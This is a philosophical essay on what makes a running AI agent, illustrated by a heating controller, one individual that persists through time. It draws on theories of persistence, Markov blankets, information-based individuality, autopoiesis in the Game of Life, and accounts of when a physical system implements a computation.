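This inference can be challenged. Simon Saunders argues that relations can still tell two electrons apart. Two electrons can share a state in which their spins are opposite in every direction. Nothing has a spin opposite to its own, so there must be two electrons. Philosophers dispute whether this explains why there are two or presupposes it. Mauro Dorato and Matteo Morganti point out that we can always count the particles in a given state, and they think this is reason enough to treat individuality as basic. Particles may also be individuals that can occupy only some of the states available to classical particles, which would explain the arrangement missing from the statistics. The physics does not settle whether particles are individuals.

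This undermines the idea that machine A's identity rests on the identity of its particles, though machine A is still an individual, since we can tell it from machine B by its location. For example, the charge in a common type of memory cell leaks away, and the machine restores it many times a second. If electrons are not individuals, there may be no fact about whether the restored charge consists of the same electrons as before. A defender of the physical proposal would do better to base the machine's identity on the board than on its particles.

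### Persistence by kind

The British philosopher David Wiggins held that what a thing can survive depends on what kind of thing it is, an idea Hobbes had stated in terms of names. A lump of clay survives squashing but a statue doesn't, so the two can occupy the same place until squashing destroys the statue and leaves the lump. Likewise, a board can survive a power cut that the run on it may not.

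This handles many of the cases, but it doesn't explain why two perfectly matching things belong to different kinds. Lynne Rudder Baker suggested that a statue is a statue because of its relation to an art world in which people admire and review it. Critics answer that people admire it as a statue because it already is one.

There is also no obvious limit on the number of kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an "instatue", which exists only while the statue is indoors. We could equally define a "day-run", which exists only while the office lights are on and the controller is running. English has no everyday word for either, but that reflects our interests. If such things don't exist, Wiggins's followers need to explain why the world contains just the kinds we have nouns for. If they do exist, there are a great many things where machine A stands, and we still have to say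 which is the agent.

For the controller, the kind that matters is "agent", and knowing how to recognise an agent doesn't tell us whether one survives a pause.

### Things as series of stages

Lewis and the American philosopher Theodore Sider explain persistence by comparing time to space, the comparison that opens Sider's *Temporal Parts*. Interstate 5 runs through Washington, Oregon and California by having a different stretch of road in each. On the doctrine of temporal parts, things last through time in the same way, by having a different part, or *stage*, at each time. The controller's noon stage exists only at noon, is part of the controller, and overlaps everything that is part of the controller at noon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Parts* calls this account perdurance and names endurance as its main rival. According to endurance, the whole controller is present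 at each moment.

The doctrine removes some of the earlier difficulties. If the clay outlasts the statue, the statue is just a stretch of the clay's history, and their being in one place is no stranger than two roads sharing a mile of pavement. Hobbes's two ships could share their early stages and later separate, and so could copies of a running program.

Temporal parts don't distinguish Lumpl from Goliath, because the two have all the same stages. Someone who believes in temporal parts, and also that things with the same parts are identical, must say that Lumpl is Goliath. They then need something like Lewis's account of "could survive squashing" to explain why we judge the two differently.

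The doctrine has a more basic limitation when applied to agents. In its standard version, any collection of stages makes up an object. One object consists of the controller's stages on machine A followed by its stages on machine B. Another consists of the stages on A alone, and a third consists of the stages on A followed by those of a toaster in another building. The doctrine implies that the first object exists but gives no reason to call it the agent. To do that, we need a relation that links the stages on A to those on B but not to the toaster's, and the doctrine does not specify one.

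### A move and a shared processor

When the engineer moves the controller from machine A to machine B, the two boards have no matter in common. This is a more complete change of matter than in the ship of Theseus, where the Athenians replaced one plank at a time and Hobbes's collector reused the old planks. If the engineer sends the file over a network, not even a disk travels between the machines. The state of B's memory depends causally on the earlier state of A's and is qualitatively like it, but neither fact makes them the same matter.

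The proposal cannot be saved by saying that the agent is always identical to whatever board it is running on. If the agent *g* runs on boards A and B, this would mean that *g* = board A and *g* = board B, so by symmetry and transitivity board A = board B. But the boards are in different places, so they are not identical. The agent must therefore be related to at least one of them in some way other than identity, such as being carried by it.

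The proposal's defender can still deny that any agent survived the move, and say that one agent stopped on A and a similar one started on B with the first one's log. This position is coherent, and it may suit an engineer who only needs to know which machine switched the heater on. But it implies that no single agent could pursue a goal both before and after the move.

A shared processor causes the opposite difficulty. Suppose machine A also runs a program that controls the lights. The processor works on the heating program for a few milliseconds, saves its place, works on the lighting program and switches back. If the agent is the processor, there is one agent with two unrelated goals. But most people would count two controllers, and an engineer can stop one without stopping the other.

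A defender might answer that each program has its own region of memory. This partly separates the programs, but they still use the same processor and may share some stored instructions. If two controllers can't have any part in common, there is therefore only one. The defender could also divide the processor's history into stages and assign them alternately to heating and lighting. This would distinguish two physical things, but nobody could make the assignment from the matter alone, without knowing which program the processor was executing at each moment.

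So the same matter can carry two runs at once, and if the controller survives its move, one agent can have entirely different matter at different times. The physical proposal is right only in that a run needs some physical carrier whenever it is running. A heating program printed in a book can't warm a room, and the states in a run have to be states of something.

The order of the words "every" and "some" matters here:

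- At every moment at which the run is going, there is some physical system that carries it.
- There is some physical system that carries the run at every moment at which it is going.

The first statement doesn't imply the second, just as every guest having a chair doesn't imply that they all have the same one. The original proposal needed the second, but the argument about printed programs supports only the first. The first still gives a run a location whenever it is going, so the engineer can stop the run by cutting the power to whatever is carrying it at that moment.

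## Finding an individual's boundary from how a system behaves

Moving a controller can replace all of its matter, and one processor can carry two controllers, so we might look for a controller's boundary in its behaviour. The engineer recognises her controller on machine B partly because it keeps reading, logging and switching as before. Several researchers have tried to make this idea exact, so that somebody with a full record of a system's behaviour could work out which individuals the system contains. They often test their definitions on simulated worlds, where they know every law and can inspect every state.

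### A glider in the Game of Life

A favourite test case comes from the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, an unlimited grid of square cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. All other cells are off at the next step.

The rule mentions only cells, yet some patterns persist, and a few of them travel. The best known is the *glider*, which has five live cells. It changes shape for three steps and regains its original shape on the fourth, one cell further along a diagonal:

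```
step 0     step 4     step 8
.#...      .....      .....
..#..      ..#..      .....
###..      ...#.      ...#.
.....      .###.      ....#
.....      .....      ..###
```

After eight steps, all five of the glider's original cells are off. The cells never move, so a glider can persist without keeping any of the cells it started with.

*The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (Beer, 2014) starts with a definition of a glider that an onlooker could use. A glider is a pattern in a three-by-three block of cells that repeats every four steps, shifted one cell horizontally and one vertically. Beer checked all 512 possible patterns in such a block and found 16 that qualify, which are the rotations and reflections of two basic shapes.

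This definition works only if the surrounding cells are off, because the same five cells would not travel in a field of live ones. Beer therefore counts the neighbouring dead cells as part of the glider. The live cells can produce the next shape only if these neighbours are off, and they help determine whether the neighbours stay off. A glider then has five live cells and seventeen dead ones (Beer, *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, 2020), and the dead cells form its edge.

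Once he had fixed this boundary, Beer could work out which surroundings a glider survives. A glider has 24 cells immediately around it, so it can have 16,777,216 different immediate surroundings. He tried them all on both basic shapes and found that 16,683,428 destroy the glider in either shape. The other 93,788 still leave a glider for at least one of the shapes, although some reverse its direction of travel.

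These figures depend on a rule for sameness. Beer counts a glider as the same one a step later if the later glider lies entirely within the earlier one's *light cone*, the region that the earlier glider could have influenced in that time. A glider that a disturbance turns round therefore still counts as the same glider. Someone could object that the disturbance destroyed one glider and created another facing the other way, while agreeing with Beer about the state of every cell. Beer's analysis shows exactly what preserves the pattern, but he had to supply the definition of a glider and the rule for following it.

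### Markov blankets

A more general method starts with a list of variables and looks for a group that the rest of the world affects only through an intermediate layer. Sort the variables into internal ones *μ*, external ones *η* and a remaining set *b*. The set *b* is a *Markov blanket* for the internal variables if

> p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b)

Once we know the blanket's state, learning the external state gives us no more information about the internal state, and vice versa.

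The term comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who used it for networks in which arrows run from causes to effects. In such a network, a variable's blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. These other causes are included because knowing an effect can make one of its causes informative about another. For example, suppose a heater and an open window both affect a room's temperature. If the room is cold although the heater is on, the window is probably open, so the window belongs in the heater's blanket.

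In 2013 the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed that living things have boundaries of this kind. He divided the blanket into *sensory* states, through which the outside affects the inside, and *active* states, through which the inside affects the outside. To find a blanket in a simulated soup of interacting particles, he used roughly the following procedure:

1. Record which elements influence which others.
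2. Find a densely connected cluster and call it the inside.
3. Put into the blanket whatever directly influences the cluster, whatever the cluster directly influences, and whatever else influences those same things.
4. Call everything else the outside.

Somebody has to choose the elements, decide how strong an influence must be to count, and say how large the cluster should be.

The heating controller fails the independence condition, although it seems to fit the rest of the scheme well. The target and the log would be internal, the latest reading sensory, the signal to the heater active, and the room external. Suppose the thermometer took its latest reading two minutes ago. The log shows whether the room was warming or cooling before that, so it helps us estimate the room's present temperature even when we already know the latest reading and the signal. The log and the room therefore remain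 statistically dependent, even though neither directly influences the other.

So the absence of direct influence does not guarantee independence at a given moment. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), by Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai, raised a related problem with Friston's wider theory that anything with a Markov blanket behaves as if it were inferring the causes of its sensory states. It showed that different papers had defined the blanket in non-equivalent ways, and gave counterexamples to a central step in the original argument. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), by Miguel Aguilera and colleagues, studied simple linear systems and found that the required conditions held only for a narrow range of settings. Friston and his co-authors replied by discussing which kinds of coupling between states preserve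 the independence. This narrows the theory to systems with those kinds of coupling.

### Blankets in models and boundaries in the world

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues made a different objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), which applies even when the mathematics is sound. They distinguished blankets in Pearl's sense, which are features of a model, from the real boundaries that Friston's followers take them to be. Finding a blanket in a model does not establish a real boundary without a further argument that the model's variables are the right ones.

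For example, one engineer's model may connect the room to the controller only through the thermometer's latest reading, which makes that reading part of the blanket. A colleague may add the voltage in the thermometer's wire to the model. The voltage can then separate the room from the controller, and the reading can be inside the boundary. The two engineers have drawn different boundaries around the same equipment, and both models may be accurate.

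A defender can accept that blankets belong to models and add that other useful quantities in science do too. If a model predicts well and keeps doing so as it becomes more detailed, that is some evidence that its divisions match something real. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the choice of model. It also leaves open whether the system helps maintain the boundary. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson treat blankets as derived modelling tools, and observe that pendulums, power grids and candles may all fit the same sort of probabilistic description as organisms. Of these, only organisms rebuild the structures that separate them from their surroundings.

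Another limitation is that a glider soon leaves its blanket behind if the blanket is a fixed set of grid cells. A flame travelling along a fuse would likewise leave a fixed blanket behind. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) addresses this with an algorithm that labels each small element as inside, boundary or outside and lets the labels change over time. The algorithm looks for the labels that make the large object's behaviour easiest to model. A piece of the fuse can therefore be outside the flame at first, then part of it, and then outside again.

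This answers the objection that blankets can't move, but not the objection from Bruineberg and his co-authors. The labels still come from the best-fitting model, and someone has to choose which small elements to record and what kinds of law the large object may follow.

### Information carried into the next moment

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues wanted a method for identifying individuals that visitors to another planet could use without knowing what its living things looked like. *The information theory of individuality* (2020) proposes that individuals are collections of parts that carry information from their past into their future. In their account, individuality comes in degrees, and one individual can contain others, as a body contains cells.

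Let S be the present state of a candidate system, E the present state of its surroundings, and S′ the system's next state. The *mutual information* I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which learning X reduces our uncertainty about Y. Together, the system and its surroundings give us I(S, E; S′) bits about what the system will do next. We can split this total in two ways:

> I(S, E; S′) = I(S; S′) + I(E; S′ | S)
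>
> I(S, E; S′) = I(E; S′) + I(S; S′ | E)

The first line asks what the system's state tells us, and then what the surroundings add. The second line takes the surroundings first.

Suppose S and E are independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Direct calculation gives the following results for three simple laws. XOR ("exclusive or") sets S′ to 1 if S and E differ and to 0 if they match.

| Law for S′ | From S alone | Added by E | From E alone | Added by S |
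|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies S | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Copies E | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| S XOR E | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

Both ways of splitting the total give the same result for copying. If S′ copies S, the bit comes from the system, and if it copies E, the bit comes from the surroundings. The results differ for XOR. Knowing S alone leaves S′ at even odds, and also knowing E determines it, so the first split assigns the whole bit to the surroundings. The second split assigns the same bit to the system.

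Neither split is wrong, because the bit depends on S and E jointly. Krakauer and colleagues therefore divide the total into four parts: information that only the system provides, information that only the surroundings provide, *shared* information that either would provide, and *complementary* information that only the two together provide. In the XOR case, all the information is complementary. If S and E had always matched and S′ copied them, it would all have been shared. They acknowledge that the exact formula for these parts is still disputed.

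They then define more than one form of individuality:

- *Organismal* individuality is I(S; S′). It adds the system's own information to the shared information.
- *Colonial* individuality is I(S; S′ | E). It adds the system's own information to the complementary information.
- *Environmental determination* is I(E; S′ | S), which measures how far the surroundings control what happens next.

A system that follows the XOR law scores zero as an organism and one bit as a colony, so the data alone do not determine how much of an individual it is.

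Krakauer and colleagues also simulated a system and an environment of one unit each, varying how strongly each influenced the system's next state. When the environment was random, a strong dependence on it appeared as environmental determination. The same dependence gave a high organismal score when the environment had memory, because the system's present state already reflected an environment that would change little.

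They interpret this as a system that has adapted to its environment. But a bare thermometer in a slowly warming room would give a similar result, since each reading predicts the next one well. A system that only follows its surroundings can therefore also have a high organismal score.

The measures also do not show where an individual ends. Moving variables from the surroundings into the system can raise the organismal and colonial scores but never lower them. For example, two unconnected memory cells in different buildings, each keeping its own random bit, score one bit each and two bits as a pair. Krakauer and colleagues accept that an exact boundary would require a further penalty on size. The choice of penalty would partly determine how large the individuals are.

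A later study of simulated ecosystems, *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, states the idea with a stopping rule. A group of species is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and if adding anything makes the prediction worse. This gives a definite boundary, but it needs a score that can fall as the group grows, which the raw quantities can't do. The study also starts with species as its units and combines the populations of all the other species into one total.

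### Patterns whose parts make one another likely

Krakauer and colleagues compare the same variables at one moment and the next. Following a glider this way would require variables that move with it, and choosing them would require finding the glider first. Martin Biehl, Takashi Ikegami and Daniel Polani avoid this problem by treating a whole pattern in space and time as the candidate individual. Krakauer and colleagues mention this work as a related attempt to discover agents in a random process.

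A *spatiotemporal pattern* in their sense assigns particular values to particular variables at particular times. One such pattern could be "these five cells are on at step 0, and those five are on at step 1". To test it, divide the pattern into parts and calculate

> log₂ [ p(whole pattern) ÷ product of the probabilities of its parts ]

We repeat this for every possible division and keep the smallest result. If it is above zero, the pattern is *integrated*, meaning that however we divide it, the whole is more probable than it would be if the parts were independent.

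Suppose a memory cell starts with a random bit and keeps it for one step. The pattern "1 now and 1 next" has probability 1/2. Its two parts also have probability 1/2 each, so their product is 1/4. The pattern's probability is twice that product, which gives a result of log₂ 2, or one bit. Now add an unrelated cell that happens to contain a 1. The larger pattern has probability 1/4. If we separate the unrelated cell from the rest, the product is also 1/4, so the result is zero and the larger pattern is not integrated. This is an improvement on a score that rises when we add an unconnected cell.

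Each pattern of values for S, E and S′ that obeys the XOR law has probability 1/4. However we divide the pattern, the probabilities of its parts multiply to 1/8, so it is integrated by one bit. No two of the three variables form an integrated pattern by themselves. We no longer have to assign the bit to either the system or its surroundings, but the resulting individual includes parts of both.

Because these patterns extend through time, we need no separate rule for persistence. An early cell and a late one belong to the same individual if they belong to the same integrated pattern. But there can be many such patterns. If a memory cell keeps its bit over four moments, any two or more of those moments form a pattern integrated by exactly one bit. That makes eleven patterns, including one of only the first and last moments. As with Unger's clouds, we have too many overlapping candidates and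 need a further rule for choosing among them.

The method also requires probabilities. If the Game of Life starts from one known grid, its rule fixes everything that follows, so every pattern that occurs has probability 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so nothing counts as integrated. To find a glider, the observer must assign probabilities to a range of possible starting grids. The calculation also grows quickly, since even ten cells can be divided into groups in more than 115,000 ways.

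### Patterns that produce themselves

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela characterized living individuals by how they produce themselves, rather than by statistics. They called such systems *autopoietic*. As Beer explains the term, a network of processes must produce the components that keep it going, and must also construct and maintain its own boundary. A living cell's contents continually rebuild its boundary, whereas the gas in a pressure vessel does nothing to repair the walls. Barandiaran and colleagues drew on this tradition when they made individuality a condition of agency.

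Maturana and Varela also distinguish a system's *organisation*, the relations that make it the kind of thing it is, from its *structure*, the particular parts that realise those relations at a given time. A cell can replace all its molecules and keep its organisation, but it disintegrates if it loses that organisation.

This is the background to Beer's decision to include a glider's dead cells. The live and dead cells together lead to the next arrangement of both, and the dead ones mark the edge. According to *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020), Beer found that gliders meet both conditions, as do blinkers, which alternate between two shapes, and blocks, which are squares of four live cells that never change. The article assumes, without formal proof, that every stable, repeating or travelling pattern in the game qualifies.

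Whether a motionless square in the Game of Life is self-producing depends on what "produce" means. Each of its four cells stays on only because the other three are on, so Beer could argue that the square persists through the interaction of its parts. But calling it self-producing may seem too generous, because the grid cells exist anyway and only their states change, whereas a living cell makes molecules that would otherwise not exist.

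Autopoiesis, at least in its original form, also depends on an observer. Beer reports that Maturana and Varela treat a unity, such as a pressure vessel, as a distinction that a community of observers makes in language, not as something given in advance. Even so, an observer who has picked out a glider can't choose what will destroy it. *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology*, a 2026 article, uses the Game of Life to argue that researchers can derive the limits of what a pattern can survive from the pattern's own dynamics. In many models of cells, by contrast, the modeller decides when the cell counts as dead.

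Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, look for variables that a system generates for itself. Statistical physicists often replace many small details with a few large-scale quantities to make their calculations easier. Horibe and Suzuki contrast this with *internal coarse-graining*, in which the system's own interactions don't depend on certain details. For example, the proteins in a cell's signalling network can combine into an astronomical number of molecular species, but their reactions depend on far fewer differences between those species, regardless of how a biologist chooses to describe the network.

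Horibe and Suzuki add that the large-scale variables must in turn constrain the small-scale processes. The bacterium *E. coli*, for instance, turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because warmth usually comes before a loss of oxygen. Bacteria can evolve to weaken this link if warmth stops preceding a loss of oxygen, so Horibe and Suzuki infer that the link is part of the organism's organisation and not just a passive effect of heat.

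The heating controller has a simple form of internal coarse-graining. Readings of 18.4 °C and 16.9 °C differ in the log but have the same effect on the heater, since both are below the 20 °C target. Anyone who studied the circuit would find this division. However, the engineer put it there, and Horibe and Suzuki distinguish organisms from artefacts built for purposes that others assign.

They concede that observers still have to discover a system's variables, and that the statistical tests for them describe the system from outside. This weakens their account less than it might seem, because a division may exist in the way a network operates even if an observer needs a model to find it. However, their account lacks a procedure that would lead any two competent observers to the same division.

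### Testing a boundary by changing things

A record of what happened may not be enough to find an individual's boundary, however one analyses it. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) demonstrates this with two simulated worlds that have identical histories. Each world is a row of two-bit cells. Two distant stretches of the row, A and B, contain the same pattern in their first bits, and the second bit of every cell is zero. In one world, nothing ever changes. In the other, the second bits move one cell to the right at each step, but because they are all zero, nothing appears to change there either.

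If some of the second bits in A are set to 1, the change never affects B in the first world but eventually reaches it in the second. The two copies are therefore isolated in the first world and connected in the second. Any method that uses only the actual history must treat the worlds alike, so telling them apart requires knowing what would happen under an intervention.

Doubrovinski's definition combines interventions with a measure of information. A series of grid regions, one at each time step, counts as one *lineage* if it meets two conditions. The contents must change by only a few bits at each step, and the later regions must preserve nearly all the information in most possible changes to the earlier ones. A lineage's contents can therefore change completely, as long as they change gradually. Two exact copies belong to different individuals if changes to one do not pass to the other.

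The main example is a world in which a cell is on at the next step if an odd number of its four nearest neighbours are on now. Any pattern spreads in four directions. For a square four cells wide, the four branches can no longer affect one another from step 4 onwards, and at steps 4, 8, 16 and so on, each branch contains an exact copy of the original square. Doubrovinski describes this as one individual splitting into four. On the same account, the ship in Hobbes's puzzle splits into two, and there is no further fact about which one is the original.

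A criterion based on information alone would count some odd combinations as individuals. For example, half of the eastern copy and half of the western copy together contain all the information that was in the original square and occupy the same number of cells. To exclude such combinations, Doubrovinski requires a region to be connected, meaning that it can't be divided into parts that are unable to affect each other within one step.

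He also proposes a test for boundaries that resembles a Markov blanket but uses interventions. It compares the effects of changing a region's contents with the effects of changing the ring of cells around it. The region is *autonomous* if changes inside it reach its successor in full while changes to the ring have almost no effect on the successor. In the four-way copying world, the ring around a four-by-four square sends 12 bits into the eastern successor at step 5, none at step 8, and 12 again at step 9. The results are the same for any other square of that size, whatever it contains, so the test does not single out any square.

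A wall built into the laws of the simulated world would pass the test too easily, since it would separate regions whatever they contained. A wall made of ordinary cell states would usually fail, because random changes would break it. Doubrovinski concludes that a convincing example needs a wall that the system repairs after damage, which is close to the boundary condition in autopoiesis. He leaves building such a world as an open problem. He also says that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, formulated the definitions, proved the theorems and wrote the text, so the longer proofs especially need independent checking. The argument from two worlds with one history is short enough for a reader to verify.

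The observer has less to specify with this method than with the others, because it considers regions of every shape and requires no probabilities for starting states. But the observer must still set the thresholds for "a few bits" and "almost no effect", and decide which parts of the system can be changed independently. For machine A, those parts might be individual memory cells, or the stored target and the entries in the log. The choice affects the results. If the machine stores the target in ordinary binary form, changing one memory cell can turn 20 °C into 4 °C, while changing the target as a whole can lower it by a single degree.

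## When a physical system counts as running a program

Every method for finding the controller in a record of behaviour needed somebody to choose the variables first. A programmer might suggest starting from the program instead. Perhaps the agent is the running computation, whatever hardware it runs on. If so, it could survive the move from machine A to machine B.

This proposal depends on there being a fact about which computation a physical system is running. The board of machine A contains voltages and currents, and nothing on it is labelled as a target temperature. An account of implementation has to explain why those voltages count as a run of the heating program rather than of some other program or none.

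### Pairing physical states with computational ones

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* attributes the simplest account to the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. On the *simple mapping account*, a system runs a computation if we can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that the changes match. Let f be the mapping from physical states to computational ones. For every step S → S′ in the computation, the following must hold:

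> if the system is in a physical state p with f(p) = S, it goes into a physical state q with f(q) = S′

Many physical states usually correspond to one computational state. In a circuit that treats anything near 5 volts as a 1, memory cells at 4.9 and 5.1 volts both hold a 1. Engineers routinely group states this way, but Putnam argued that if any grouping is allowed, every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton.

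### A rock that runs every automaton

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object runs every *finite automaton* that takes no inputs. A finite automaton has a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. Without inputs, the present state alone fixes the next one. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument using a rock watched from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B.

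1. Let s1 be the collection of all the complete physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the collection for the second minute, and so on up to s7.
2. Check that no complete state belongs to two of these collections. Putnam argued that none does, because signals from natural clocks, such as changing gravity and radiation, always reach the rock and keep it from being in exactly the same state twice.
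3. Define state a as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and state b as "s2 or s4 or s6".
4. Map a to A and b to B.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical state | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Group | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| Automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The rock has gone through ABABABA, as the automaton requires. Without changing the rock, we can make it run an automaton that cycles through three states by grouping the same seven collections differently: s1, s4 and s7 become A; s2 and s5 become B; and s3 and s6 become C.

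Putnam concluded that having a mind can't consist in running the right computation. The same argument applies to agents. If being a particular agent consisted in running a particular automaton without inputs, a paperweight or a desk would be that agent.

Chalmers sees no objective line between natural and artificial states that would rule out "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" as a real state, so he doesn't rely on that objection. He also rejects the complaint that Putnam's states change with time. Putnam uses the clock times only to pick out which physical states belong to each group, and the groups then stay fixed.

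### States that did not occur

Chalmers objects instead that Putnam's rock matches the automaton only by accident. To run a computation, a system must be one that *would* go into the right next state however it reached its present one. If somebody had picked up the rock at 12:01, its state a moment earlier would have been the same, but it might then have gone into a state outside b. Putnam argued that the rock's state at one time, together with its surroundings, determines its next state. Chalmers points out that this argument also relies on the surroundings during the following minute, which already include whatever might have disturbed the rock.

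Most automata also have states that a given run never reaches. Suppose ours has four states and the steps A → B, B → A, C → D and D → A. The rock went through ABABABA, so nothing in it corresponds to C or D. Putnam's mapping covers only a *trace*, the sequence of states on one run, but the automaton also specifies what would have happened if it had started in another state.

However, Chalmers shows that a system can meet this stricter condition quite easily. It needs only a *clock*, a part that reliably passes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it in. We can map each combination of clock and dial to a state of the four-state automaton:

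| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B |

The dial was at 1, so the system never entered C or D. Had it been at 2, the system would have gone from C to D and then to A, as the rule requires. With enough dial positions, and a clock that doesn't run out of states, the same method works for every automaton without inputs. Chalmers thinks most physical systems contain a dial and such a clock, so he accepts Putnam's result in a slightly weakened form. He concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, since their states only form lines that end in loops.

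The controller's next state depends on its present state and on a thermometer reading, so a clock that ignores the thermometer can't run the controller's program. But Chalmers finds that if a system has a dial and keeps a separate record of every input, it runs *every* automaton that shares its outward behaviour. Consider a device that outputs zero whatever number it receives, and an elaborate automaton that works out whether each number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the device also has a dial and keeps a list of its inputs, it counts as running the elaborate automaton, a result Chalmers calls counterintuitive.

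### Parts that can vary independently

He closes the loophole by requiring the computation's state to have parts. In a *combinatorial state automaton*, a state is a list of values, and a rule determines how each new value depends on the old values and the inputs. A physical system runs the automaton only if each value in the list corresponds to a separate region of the system and the rule holds for every combination of values.

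Suppose machine A stores the target in one region and the latest reading in another. The target can be 18 °C or 20 °C, and the reading can be 17, 19 or 21 °C. The heater signal has to be right for all six combinations. For example, with a reading of 19 °C, the heater must come on if the target is 20 °C and stay off if the target is 18 °C. A rock has no pair of regions that behave this way.

Keeping a record of inputs in each region doesn't help. Each region's next value may depend on what the other regions contain, so every region would have to copy the contents of all the others at every step. With three regions, the records would triple in length at each step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length after 100 steps. Chalmers concludes that no physically possible system could run a complex automaton in this way. He admits that an impossibly large system would still count as running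 one under his definition, and he leaves fixing the definition to future work. One possible fix is to require a uniform causal mechanism behind each step.

His condition may also be too strict. Operating systems can move a program's data in memory, so the log may not occupy one region throughout a run. Chalmers suggests a two-stage definition, in which the machine runs a larger automaton that includes the records of where everything is, and this automaton stands in a purely mathematical relation to the heating program.

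Bishop's rejoinder, *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open physical system implements the trace of an automaton's run. This claim matters if only what happens during a run counts. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle about conscious experience from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. If we disable a part of the system that is idle anyway, some statements about what the system would have done become false, yet it seems strange that this could remove an experience.

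Agency differs from experience here. A recording of Monday's heater signals, played back into the heater on a day with identical weather, has the same trace as the controller. But it would not switch the heater on in response to an unexpected cold reading, so it isn't trying to keep the room warm. We ascribe a goal partly because of what a system would do in other circumstances, so an account of running agents can reasonably include facts about what the system would do.

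Chalmers accepts that one system can run many automata at once. If a powerful computer ran two programs that were each sufficient for a mind, he would expect two minds. He suggests ascribing mental properties to a pair of a system and an automaton it runs. This would solve the earlier problem of the processor that controls both the heating and the lights, because one processor running two programs makes two pairs.

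### A gate with two descriptions

Even Chalmers's conditions don't always select a single computation. Wiggershaus, in *Towards a Unified Theory of Implementation*, discusses a logic gate whose output is 5 volts if both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. What it computes depends on which voltage stands for "true":

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V means true | If 0 V means true |
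|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |

In the fourth column, the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes AND. In the last column, it is true when at least one input is true, so the gate computes OR. Examining the gate more closely won't decide between them, because its causal structure and what it would do with other inputs are the same under both labellings. Wiggershaus notes that many other gates and computing systems have the same ambiguity.

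The ambiguity affects the controller's description more than its actions. Suppose the gate switches the heater, with one input at 5 volts when the room is cold and the other at 5 volts when someone is in the room. On the AND description, the heater comes on if the room is cold and occupied. On the OR description, it stays off if the room is warm or empty. Both describe the same behaviour.

But if an agent is a pair of a system and a computation, pairing the gate with AND and with OR would give us two agents operating one heater. To count them as one, we need a rule for treating relabelled computations as the same, which requires saying when two programs are the same.

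### Functions, users and models

One way to choose among descriptions is to ask what a system is for. Piccinini, in *Does Computation Require Representation?*, defends a *mechanistic account*, on which a computing system has the function of manipulating physical vehicles, such as voltages, by a rule that depends on differences between them. Rocks have no such function, so they don't compute. One reader of his post objected that simple enzymes might still count as computing. The account also allows for mistakes, which a pure mapping doesn't easily do. If the function of machine A's circuit is to switch the heater on when the temperature is below the target, and it fails to, it has miscomputed. For the ambiguous gate, a defender could say that the rule concerns the voltages themselves and that "AND" and "OR" are names we add afterwards.

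As Wiggershaus explains, Piccinini defines a function as a stable contribution to an organism's goals, which can be biological, such as survival, or subjective, such as wanting a warm office. The controller's function therefore comes from the people who use it. Wiggershaus objects that we can't use biological goals to judge whether a computer program is correct, and that if subjective goals count, the computation depends on somebody's mind.

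In later work with Neal Anderson, Piccinini added a stricter condition on mappings. All the physical states that correspond to one computational state must be equally informative about the course of the computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a rock warming in the morning sun from temperature T to T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101. But we can also tell from the temperature whether a 0 is the first or the second, which we can't tell from the computational state alone, so the mapping fails.

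In a review of Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's *The Physical Signature of Computation*, Kersten (2026) reports that they use this condition against an argument, inspired by Chalmers, that every system runs every computation. They call an implementation *robust* if it meets the condition and *strong* if an agent can also use the system to compute. Kersten wonders whether the new account makes the mechanistic one obsolete, though Anderson and Piccinini consider the two compatible. The condition doesn't resolve the gate's ambiguity, since 5 volts carries as much information when it means "false" as when it means "true".

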